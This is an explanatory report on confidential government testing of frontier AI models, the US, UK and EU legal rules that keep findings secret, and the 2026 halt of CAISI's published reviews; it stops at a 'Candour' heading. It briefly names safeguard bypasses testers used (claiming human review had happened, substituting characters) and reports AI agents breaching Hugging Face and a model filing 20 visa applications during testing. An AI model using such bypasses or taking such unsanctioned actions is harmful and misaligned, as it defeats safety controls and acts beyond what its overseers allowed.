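# Confidential Government Access to AI Labs and Public Accountability

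## What government overseers can see, and the rules that keep it private

Frontier developers (companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) let government officials examine some of their models before public release. The officials often get more access than any customer, including unreleased models, versions with the safeguards removed, internal documents and conversations with staff. In exchange, they accept limits on what they may tell anyone else. These limits protect commercial secrets and keep dangerous technical details from people who would misuse them, but they also make it hard for the public to check whether the officials are doing their job and how well they do it.

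Suppose a government tester finds, three weeks before a launch, that a new model will help plan a cyberattack if the user phrases the request in a particular way. She tells the developer, which may fix the fault. The developer may instead decide that the fault is tolerable and launch on schedule, and the tester's superiors may let the matter drop. In either case, the public sees a new model go on sale, perhaps with a note in its documentation that a government body tested it.

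Outsiders sometimes learn more. CAISI, the US Commerce Department centre that tests frontier models, worked with Anthropic on tests showing that users could get past the company's safety mechanisms by claiming that human review had already happened or by substituting characters. Anthropic then fixed these flaws, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). But the public learns of such fixes mostly when a company chooses to describe them. When NIST (2025), the standards agency that houses CAISI, announced that testing had led to security improvements at OpenAI and Anthropic, it referred readers to the companies' blog posts for details. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. That figure doesn't show how many evaluations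 found a serious fault, or how many faults developers left in place.

### Who has access, and on what footing

CAISI gets access to models through agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed memorandums of understanding with its predecessor in 2024, according to SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, bringing the number of developers to five, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. NIST wrote that evaluators from other parts of government may take part, that the agreements allow testing in classified environments, and that developers frequently hand over models with reduced or removed safeguards. When a model refuses a dangerous request, testers learn little about what it could do for someone who got around the refusal.

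No law obliges any of the five to take part. CAISI itself lacks permanent legal standing, as SecureWorld noted, so its mandate depends on whoever runs the Commerce Department and the White House. In autumn 2026 the administration renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to a report by The Information carried in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The Associated Press reported in November that the centre had no permanent leader and that the administration had asked its officials to report informally to a White House office. The centre's budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's,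 according to the same story, which La Nación ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. By November the centre had also stopped publishing its research.

That counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), also depends on voluntary agreements and has been fairly open about what it wants from them. AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* asks for a "helpful only" version of each model (one that does not refuse harmful requests), the ability to switch safeguards on and off, the ability to train the model further, the developer's own test results, and regular technical talks with the people who know the model best. Britain has no major developer of its own, so the institute needs the US government's tolerance as well as the companies' consent. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*,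 relayed a Politico report that the US Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, a change that NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* attributes to a reversal by the US government. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, he said a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

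The European Commission's AI Office has much stronger legal powers. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents. If those leave doubts about compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access through a programming interface or to the source code. It can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and it can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, the Commission gets deep access late in this process, while CAISI and UK AISI get it routinely, before anyone suspects a breach.

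California's Office of Emergency Services can also compel disclosure, but it receives only written reports. Under Senate Bill 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, developers must report critical safety incidents to the office, and the largest must also send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The office has no right to test models, so it largely depends on what companies write, and the legislature exempted these filings from the state's public records law. The state can also act through the courts. When Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026, he alleged that a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

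A federal reporting duty may also be forming. In October 2026 Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form during testing. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI policy, then called reporting and repairing such incidents a national security obligation but named no penalty for companies that fail to comply, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). A week later the head of the force, Jay Clayton, cited the case as a reason it was still considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The government's own statements thus left it unclear that autumn whether American developers had to report incidents to the federal government.

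Private evaluators, who are easily confused with government overseers, also see inside the companies. OpenAI has promised "deep access" to four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, and the signatories of a voluntary White House accord agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Some of these evaluators will publish what they find. But the companies choose them and, as the Associated Press noted, can limit their access or drop them.

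So the overseers with the deepest access mostly cannot compel it. The two institutes that routinely handle unreleased models have no legal power to demand access to them, and the AI Office gained that power only in August.

### Raw material, findings and the rules of the process

Arguments about secrecy in this field often go wrong because people use one word for the raw material, the findings and the rules of the process. The raw material is what the overseer handles, including the model's weights (the numbers, learned in training, that make up the model), source code, training data, incident logs and the exact prompts that broke a safeguard. The findings are what the overseer concludes from that material, for instance that the safeguards fail in one attempt out of ten, or that the developer knew and launched anyway. The rules of the process determine which models are tested, what the tests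 measure, what result counts as a failure, who is told about it and what happens next.

A government can keep its test prompts, results or standards private and still publish the others. For example, it could announce that a model failed without releasing any prompts. The United States has recently kept even the standard private. The White House announced on 3 August 2026 that it had finalised a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models, but it did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or the date on which companies would start to use it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Outsiders therefore cannot check whether officials follow their own rules.

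Findings and raw material are harder to separate in practice. For example, the finding that a safeguard gives way when the user claims a human has reviewed the request can also be used to bypass that safeguard until the developer fixes the fault. A more general summary, such as "testers bypassed the safeguards by a simple deception", avoids this problem but is harder for other experts to check.

Some of the secrecy protects the overseers from the companies. UK AISI asks developers to guarantee that they will not log its tests, and it wants to share enough for a developer to trust and act on a result without revealing its full testing method. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to answer them. Institute staff work in named groups on a need-to-know basis and use code names for each main company and pre-deployment test, so that colleagues in other groups need not learn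 whose model is being tested.

### The layers of secrecy

Several overlapping sets of rules keep this information private. The simplest is a contract, either a non-disclosure agreement or a confidentiality clause in a broader agreement. It requires the overseer to keep secret whatever the two sides define as confidential, which can include the findings and the fact that a test took place. NIST's announcement of the May 2026 agreements describes what they allow but does not mention any confidentiality terms. A developer has little need to sue over a breach of a voluntary agreement, because it can stop sending models.

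However, an American agency cannot override the public's statutory rights by promising confidentiality. The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) gives anyone the right to request records that a federal agency holds, and the agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. Because FOIA covers only agency records, a requester has no claim to a model's weights if CAISI queries the model on the developer's servers and the weights stay there. Test logs, correspondence and reports in CAISI's files are covered, so CAISI must release them on request unless they are exempt.

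Exemption 4 covers trade secrets, as well as privileged or confidential commercial or financial information that an agency obtains from a person. For decades after a 1974 appeals court decision, *National Parks v. Morton*, most courts read "confidential" narrowly. They usually asked whether disclosure would cause the company substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get such information in future.

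The Supreme Court threw out the competitive-harm requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop in the country took in through the food stamp programme. The department refused, lost at trial because the judge found no substantial competitive harm, and chose not to appeal. A supermarket trade association appealed instead. Writing for six justices, Neil Gorsuch relied on the ordinary meaning of "confidential". He held that information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has received it under an assurance of privacy. The Court left open whether the assurance is necessary. Stephen Breyer, writing for the other three, would also have required genuine harm to the owner's business.

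For frontier AI, this connects the first two layers. If a developer keeps its internal test results private and gives them to CAISI under a promise of confidentiality, the results almost automatically meet the *Argus Leader* standard. The promise in the contract then becomes part of the legal ground for refusing a member of the public who requests them.

Exemption 4 still has two limits. First, under a 2016 amendment to FOIA, an agency may withhold a record only if it reasonably foresees harm to an interest that the exemption protects, or if another law forbids release. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), a federal appeals court held that for Exemption 4 this means harm to the company's commercial or financial interests, which brings back a weaker version of the test that *Argus Leader* had removed. The second limit comes from the words "obtains from a person". In *Bloomberg v. Board of Governors of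 the Federal Reserve System*, a 2010 case about emergency lending, the same court held that details of loans the Federal Reserve had itself made were not information obtained from the borrowing banks. A judge might well say the same of a score that CAISI produced with its own tests. Exemption 4 would then protect most of the raw material but few of the findings, except where a finding would reveal what the company supplied.

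Officials also have a personal reason to be cautious. Under the Trade Secrets Act, federal employees who disclose a company's confidential business information without legal authority face dismissal, a fine and up to a year in prison. An employee who is unsure whether the Act covers a paragraph will usually leave it out.

**Classification.** Exemption 1 covers classified information, which the government restricts to people with a security clearance because its release could harm national security. The government imposes this secrecy for its own reasons, regardless of the developer's wishes. Under Executive Order 13526 of 2009, only designated officials can make the initial decision to classify information, and only if the government owns, produced or controls it and it falls under a listed subject. These subjects include weapons of mass destruction and scientific or technological matters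 related to national security, so the results of a government test of a model's skill at cyberattack or weapons design could easily qualify.

The same order forbids officials to classify information in order to conceal a violation of law, inefficiency or administrative error, or to spare a person or organisation embarrassment. This rule addresses the concern here, but outsiders can do little to enforce it because they cannot see the classified document, and judges in FOIA cases tend to defer to an agency's account of the danger of disclosure. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told the Associated Press that the administration was framing model safety as a national security matter that needs executive discretion and secrecy.

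**Statutory confidentiality.** Exemption 3 applies where Congress has told an agency in another statute to withhold a particular kind of information. One such law, which may matter a good deal for AI testing, covers cooperative research and development agreements, in which a federal laboratory and a company each contribute staff, equipment or information. CAISI has signed at least one, with the non-profit OpenMined, according to NIST's *Announcement*. The 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were memorandums, and NIST did not specify the legal form of the 2026 ones when it announced them. If the 2026 agreements or later ones are research agreements, the law, as reproduced in OpenJurist's *15 USC 3710a*, bars the laboratory from disclosing trade secrets or confidential business information that it gets from the company. The laboratory's director may also choose to withhold information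 produced by the joint work, even from FOIA requests, if it would have counted as confidential coming from the company. The law does not protect information that isn't commercial.

Europe's equivalent is Article 78 of the AI Act, which binds the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act, including outside experts. They must protect trade secrets and source code, the effectiveness of inspections and audits, public and national security, legal proceedings, and classified information. They may request only the data they strictly need. The article still lets authorities issue warnings, and it carries over a provision of EU trade secrets law that protects people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest. Separately, anyone can ask the Commission for documents under the EU's access rules. Unlike FOIA's Exemption 4, those rules allow an overriding public interest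 to outweigh a company's commercial interests.

British law falls between the two. UK AISI is part of a government department, so the UK's Freedom of Information Act applies to it. The Act exempts information whose disclosure would be likely to damage commercial interests, subject to a public interest test. It also exempts information given in confidence, but the test does not apply in the same way.

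The layers differ most in how long they last and in who can remove them.

| Layer | How long it lasts | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|
| Contract or non-disclosure agreement | As long as the parties agreed | The developer, or both parties together |
| Exemption 4 and the Trade Secrets Act | As long as the information stays private | The developer, by consent; a judge who finds that the exemption does not apply |
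| Classification (Exemption 1) | Until a date or event that the classifier sets, normally within 10 to 25 years; agencies can extend it for some records | The classifying official or a superior; an interagency appeals panel; the president |
| Research-agreement law: the company's own information | No end date | The developer, by publishing it; Congress, by changing the law |
| Research-agreement law: results of the joint work | Up to five years | The laboratory director, who need not impose it |
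| Article 78 of the AI Act | No end date, though authorities must delete data they no longer need | The developer, by publishing it; the Commission or a court, under the exceptions |

Because these protections overlap, removing one may not make any information public. If a developer waives confidentiality under its contract, a classified test result stays classified. Even if the president then declassifies the result, that does not release the company's source code. A FOIA requester has to overcome every exemption that applies. Agencies can also invoke Exemption 5, which covers internal drafts and deliberations and so can protect an evaluation that nobody has signed off on.

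### Accountability and capture

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, gave the standard account of accountability in "Analysing and Assessing Accountability" (2007). He treats it as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. All of these have to be present, so a company that publishes a safety report and takes no questions is transparent to a degree but not accountable. Accountability is public when it takes place in the open, in front of citizens or people who answer to them.

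Frontier AI involves two such relationships, since the developer answers to the overseer and the overseer answers to the public. Confidentiality may help the first, because a company that trusts the overseer will show it more. It blocks the first step of the second, which is explanation, because people cannot question or judge conduct that nobody has explained to them. Most of the disagreement about secrecy is over how much of the overseer's accountability to the public should be given up to strengthen the developer's accountability to the overseer.

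The second relationship is mainly supposed to prevent regulatory capture. The economist George Stigler argued in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) that industries commonly acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), apply a stricter standard, under which regulation is captured only if it repeatedly turns away from the public interest towards the industry's, and the industry intended and worked for that result. Bribery is rarely necessary. Officials may hope for a job at the company, rely on it for information, or come to see its problems the way its staff do. Captured oversight serves the industry in place of the public, while effective oversight finds serious faults where they exist and gets them corrected. Both can look equally quiet from outside, and it is unclear whether any outsider could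 tell them apart.

Political control is different from capture and can occur without it. If a White House buried a test result to avoid a diplomatic quarrel, it would escape public accountability without having been captured by a company. If it buried the result as a favour to the developer, that would be capture too. The critics whom the Associated Press described in November worried both that the executive branch was politicising CAISI's work and that someone might alter or mute the centre's findings in deference to the tech industry.

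## How the United States stopped publishing its AI test results in 2026

By the spring of 2026 CAISI had tested dozens of models and published results for a handful of them. A newspaper, citing unnamed sources, reported that White House officials told the centre in June to stop publishing its reviews. The administration then wrote a new procedure for reviewing models before release, kept the text secret and defended that decision in a lawsuit.

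### What CAISI published before June

NIST announced on 5 May that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of state-of-the-art models that companies had not yet released. It did not list them. Only two published reports appear to deal with American models in any depth. Both date from late 2024, when the centre was still the US AI Safety Institute, and were joint work with its British counterpart. One covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other OpenAI's o1. The American testers reported that in most cases they had got around the safeguards built into Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that the model answered questions it should have refused.

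No comparable report on an American model seems to have followed. From 2025 the centre's published evaluations were about Chinese models. In September of that year, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. In November CAISI evaluated Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI has also published an assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which found that the model's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models' safeguards did, but that it resisted hijacking better than other Chinese models.

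This pattern reflects government policy. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration told CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models where appropriate. The Chinese models are also open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, so CAISI can test them without an agreement and owes their developers no confidentiality.

The centre published only a small share of its evaluations, and the size of that share depends on what the figure of 40 includes. NIST gave the figure right after describing the tests that its agreements with developers make possible, and referred to "such evaluations". If the figure covers only those tests, it excludes the reports on Chinese models, and the public had seen detailed results for about one evaluation in twenty. If it covers all the centre's evaluations, the share is roughly one in eight. Either way, the public rarely saw what the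 centre had found in an American model, even before anyone told it to stop publishing.

### The June order and the reported halt

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on AI security. Klare (2026) explained in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* that the order authorises the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's signals intelligence agency, to decide when a model is advanced enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may submit such models for government review before release, which gives them time to fix any flaws the reviewers find. The order also provides for a classified benchmarking process and a clearinghouse through which government and industry would find and fix software vulnerabilities together.

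Developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before its wider release, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. An earlier draft reportedly set the period at 90 days.

The order gave a large part of the work to the NSA, which classifies most of what it does and whose officials have little practice explaining decisions to the public. By contrast, CAISI's parent, NIST, exists largely to develop and publish measurements and standards.

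A week later, on 9 June, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials, including Sean Cairncross, the White House's National Cyber Director, had directed CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while the government put the order into effect. The centre would keep testing models and working with other agencies. The *Journal* said the instruction came amid growing concern that people could misuse advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. Its report, which Gizmodo summarised, relied on unnamed sources.

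The same *Journal* article called the order a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and its sources said some officials believed the order was giving a new group work that CAISI already did. Caution about dangerous information and rivalry inside the administration could each explain the halt, and the reporting doesn't show which mattered more. The reporting offers less support for the idea that AI companies asked for the halt. A week earlier, OpenAI had called for the government to strengthen CAISI, although a company can want a well-funded tester without wanting it to publish its results.

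No official appears to have confirmed the instruction on the record. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston told the *Journal* only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. Later events support the claim that reports stopped. In August members of Congress began asking why, and in November the Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Accounts of Cairncross's role in the halt and the reason for it still depend on the *Journal*'s unnamed sources.

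### The Kimi K3 report

The halt had at least one exception. On 23 July, six weeks after the *Journal*'s article, CAISI and UK AISI jointly published test results for Kimi K3, a model Moonshot AI had released a week earlier. The company planned to make the model's weights public a few days later.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the testers' two main exercises. One was ExploitBench, a public test developed at Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model known vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and the model has to turn them into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. The most serious outcome lets the attacker run any code on the target machine. Kimi K3 reached it in none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models reached it in 20 on average.

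The second exercise, a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one attempt out of ten, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps. The network had no active defenders, and its designers had built in an attack path, so the result is better evidence of how the models would perform against weakly protected systems than against well-guarded ones.

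UK AISI and CAISI named the Chinese models but not the leading American ones. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) could report only that top American models averaged 76.2%, against 32.2% for Kimi K3. CAISI had been more open in September 2025, when its DeepSeek report identified the American models in the comparison as OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4.

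The testers had switched off the system-level safeguards on the closed American models. Readers learn that some American systems are highly capable attackers without those safeguards, but not which companies made them. The testers noted that the public versions have the safeguards enabled, but did not report how well they work. They did report that Kimi K3's own safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks.

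It is unclear why this report was published despite the pause. Officials may have read the pause as covering only American models, or British co-authorship may have made the results harder to withhold. "Stopped publishing" is therefore slightly too strong. It also overstates the change for American models, because detailed reports on them had apparently stopped appearing long before June.

### The unpublished framework

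Around 1 August, the White House finished the framework of rules for the order's voluntary review but did not publish it. Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, wrote on 7 August that the process could influence how companies develop and use advanced AI even though many details remained confidential.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit that litigates over abuses of executive power, immediately objected to the framework. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) set out the group's complaint that the administration had described the framework only in general terms and had not said which companies were taking part or what law it was relying on. The group also argued that the executive branch was in effect choosing which companies could release their products and which customers could use them, although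 the administration calls the framework voluntary.

The White House told reporters that parts of the evaluation have to stay secret and that tests bearing on national security could contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*. A spokesperson said that just because things were unclassified did not mean officials were "going to broadcast them to everyone." The remark implied that at least some of the material was unclassified, and it did not identify a specific harm from publishing it.

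### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

On 7 August Protect Democracy filed a FOIA request for the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority behind it. On 1 September it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and the Commerce and Treasury departments in federal court in Washington. Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* quotes the group's description of the framework as a "secret de facto regulatory regime". The group also asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that takes effect before the case is decided, to get the unclassified material by 30 September. Its supporting witnesses included Josh Becker, a California state senator, and Justin Hendrix, editor of the website Tech Policy Press.

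The government released its first records within two weeks. The 132 pages came from the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and officials had redacted nearly all of them. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, posted images of page after page of grey blocks. The records revealed nothing about the rules, and he could learn little from them except that Michael Kratsios, who directs the office, and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

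On 15 September the two sides filed a joint report to the court in which Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the text of the framework, the documents identifying the "trusted partners" under it, the terms that AI companies accept when they join a clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE, and records showing the legal authority for both. GOLD EAGLE is presumably the cybersecurity clearinghouse that the June order called for.

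On 30 October, ONCD replied to Protect Democracy on behalf of all four defendants. It said it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would not release any part of them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* noted that the refusal came despite an agreement the two sides had made in September.

The letter came with a Vaughn index, a list in which an agency describes each record it is withholding and gives the legal ground for doing so. The index is named after *Vaughn v. Rosen*, which the federal appeals court in Washington decided in 1973. Robert Vaughn, a law professor, had asked the Civil Service Commission for its evaluations of how other agencies managed their staff. The commission refused with only a general justification. The court reasoned that requesters cannot argue about documents they have never seen, and that judges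 should not have to search the files to work out why the government withheld them. It therefore required agencies to itemise what they withhold and match each part to an exemption.

Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) gives the fullest account of this index, based on the copy that Protect Democracy posted. The records correspond to the four parts of the request as follows.

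| What Protect Democracy asked for | What the government listed | Exemptions it claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the framework | A seven-page document, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Documents identifying trusted partners | 28 records, 46 pages in all, dated 25 June to 17 September: emails and one Commerce Department letter to AI labs | 1, 3 and 4 |
| Legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE | A seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 5 |
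| GOLD EAGLE participation terms | No record described that way | None |

The main document in dispute is seven pages long. The government's case for withholding it starts with Exemption 1, which covers classified information. In the letter, officials wrote that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "grave damage to national security". That seems inconsistent with the White House's earlier remarks about unclassified material. Perhaps the framework was always classified and the spokesperson was talking about something else, or perhaps officials classified it later. The executive order on classification allows that even after a FOIA request has arrived, but only document by document and under the direction of a senior official. If parts of the text are unclassified, the government needs another exemption to withhold each of them, because FOIA requires agencies to release whatever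 they can reasonably separate from the exempt portions.

Exemption 3 requires a separate statute, and the government cited the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. That law protects cyber threat indicators (signs of an attack or a weakness) and defensive measures that companies share with the government. A policy document written by officials doesn't seem to fit either description, though a section that drew on what companies had shared might.

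Exemption 5 protects legal advice, communications with the president and internal deliberations. Courts have long refused to let agencies use the protection for deliberations to hide a policy they have adopted and now apply, since by then the deliberation is over. The protection for presidential communications is broader and can cover final documents. But in 2013 a federal judge in Washington ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on global development, because the White House had circulated it widely across the government and it worked more like secret law than confidential advice. Protect Democracy could make a similar argument about rules that outside companies have to follow. However, the ruling doesn't bind other judges, and it wouldn't help if the framework is properly classified, because the government needs only one valid exemption to withhold a passage.

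The 28 messages to AI labs identify trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before its general release. The government reasoned that the names derive from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted to ONCD for national security purposes. A customer list plainly qualifies for Exemption 4. But the government itself decides which customers to clear, and a judge could treat that decision differently from the information behind it, as with the Federal Reserve's emergency loans. In practice, though, publishing the decision would reveal the customer's name.

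The earliest of these messages in the index is dated 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were telling labs which partners had clearance before the rules were finished. This gives some support to Protect Democracy's claim that the government was deciding which customers got access, but it doesn't show that officials ever turned a customer down. They may have approved every name a company sent them, which would make the clearance a formality. Finding out would require the messages themselves or information from the companies.

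The only record the government offered on its legal authority is a draft, evidently an early version of the order that the president signed nine days later. According to Bot Mutiny, the government said the draft included a discussion of authorities between ONCD and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on what the law permits. The final order is public, including the powers it cites. The index contains no finished document that explains what law supports the framework or GOLD EAGLE. A truly voluntary programme needs little legal authority, which may be why nobody wrote an explanation. Its absence would matter more if companies felt unable to refuse.

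Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these claims by 6 November, and none is known to have followed by late November. Judges usually decide FOIA cases on written submissions, in which the agency defends its index with sworn statements and the requester challenges it. The judge may also read the documents in private, which would be easy here because there are only 60 pages.

### CAISI by November

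The centre lost two directors while the lawsuit went on. The government hired the first in April and fired him within days, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (8 November). His replacement was evidently Chris Fall, whom MeriTalk described in May as newly appointed. He resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

Two former government officials told AP that the centre had an informal reporting line to the White House. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the centre. The planned move of three senior officials to the White House is consistent with the former officials' account.

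An informal reporting line is harder for outsiders to follow than a formal one. When an agency formally answers to a particular official, Congress and the press know whom to ask about a delayed or altered finding. The centre still formally belongs to the Commerce Department, but the person shaping its priorities may work elsewhere. AP also reported a more hopeful view from people it did not name, that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The centre could use both on its present budget, but neither would require it to publish anything.

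The pause also outlasted the reason given for it. The *Journal*'s sources had tied it to carrying out the June order. The framework was ready by the start of August and officials were already clearing partners, but more than three months later AP still described the centre as publishing no research.

Some publishing resumed on 24 November, when the centre released draft guidance for public comment (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI, and "uplift" means the extra help a person gets from a model with a task such as planning an attack. The guidance covers how to run uplift tests and does not report results for any company's model. Comments are open until 22 February 2027.

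## The case for keeping findings confidential

American officials said little in public about why they stopped publishing test results, beyond general appeals to national security. A stronger argument, which people who distrust this administration could accept, is that an overseer who keeps findings confidential will see more, and that this benefits the public more than reading reports would. No official seems to have made the full argument in one place, but parts of it appear in the June order, in developers' accounts of working with government testers, and in older court decisions on bank examination.

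It runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers can refuse deep access, or give the overseer less of it.
2. Publication costs developers something, so they give less access as publication becomes likelier.
3. Company staff and government examiners speak more frankly when outsiders won't read what they say.
4. Some findings would help an attacker.
5. Outsiders can misread a finding and do harm by acting on the mistake.
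6. Rivals and foreign states read public reports too.

Supporters conclude that an overseer who keeps findings confidential will prevent more harm than one who publishes them. That conclusion also depends on the overseer acting on what it learns, and none of the six premises gives any reason to expect that it will.

### Why a developer might refuse

President Trump's June order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lets developers give the government access to a covered model "subject to appropriate confidentiality" and nondisclosure requirements, among others. It specifies that nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing of new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warns that the scheme will have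 gaps if major developers decline to take part. It also mentions a drawback for those that join: officials may ask more probing questions about a model's architecture, training data and test results.

Developers also benefit from giving the government access. Anthropic wrote in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that the testers' work had "materially improved the security of our systems". Sam Altman called the review of OpenAI's Astra model "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

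Suppose a lab gains 10 from giving the government access but would lose 15 if the findings were published, through lower sales, bad press and hints to rivals. If the lab thinks publication has probability *p*, it expects to gain 10 − 15*p* by taking part and 0 by refusing, so it takes part only if *p* is below two-thirds. If an overseer credibly promises secrecy, *p* falls to zero and the lab takes part.

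If refusal carries a penalty of 20, the lab accepts even when publication is certain, because taking part leaves it at 10 − 15 = −5 rather than −20. Any penalty above 5 would be enough, since it would exceed the difference between the lab's loss from publication and its benefit from access.

The fear of losing access supports secrecy mainly where a lab can refuse access without serious consequences. The European Commission can fine a developer that refuses, so it has much less need to offer secrecy in exchange for access. The American scheme is somewhere in between. A legal analysis on Mondaq suggested that participation may be close to mandatory, because a developer that refuses risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. In the model, that pressure works as a penalty. The more officials rely on it, the less convincingly they can argue that labs would leave if the government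 published its findings.

A refusal hurts a lab's reputation only if people hear about it, and CBS News noted that neither the government nor the companies have to say whether a company took part. If officials published only the names of participants, refusing would do more damage to a lab's reputation, and the government could then publish more with less risk that labs would refuse.

Labs also differ in how much they would lose from publication. A lab whose AI model has a serious fault might lose 30, and it would refuse access once the chance of publication exceeded one in three. If access is voluntary and findings are published, the labs that most need testing may be the first to drop out. I find this the most persuasive argument for secrecy in the model, though it too disappears if labs lose enough by refusing.

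The model leaves out a lab's option to limit access without refusing it, by handing over a weaker version of its AI system or fewer documents. Suppose this limited access is worth 6 to the lab, and publishing the less detailed findings would reduce that value by only 4.

| Chance of publication | Value of full access | Value of narrow access |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 6 |
| 25% | 6.25 | 5 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 4 |
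| 100% | −5 | 2 |

The lab switches to narrow access once the chance of publication passes about 36%, and it never refuses outright. A penalty for refusal doesn't change this, because the lab is still taking part. To prevent it, a law would have to specify what access includes. *Under the Radar*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, describes a similar gap in the June order. The order covers models that a company plans to release, but company staff already use unreleased models that the institute estimates are about two months ahead of the public ones. One of the institute's proposals is for the president to require companies to submit any new model that beats their previous best.

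All these numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends on setting the harm to the lab from publication at 15. If the harm were less than 10, the lab would take part even when publication was certain. There is some reason to think a summary would do fairly little harm, since Anthropic has itself proposed that covered developers publish summaries of their test procedures and results, with redactions for trade secrets and anything that would endanger the public or the model's security. But a company that writes its own summary controls the wording and timing, so a government report could harm it more. Whether any developer has actually withdrawn over a published report is a separate, factual question.

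### Candour

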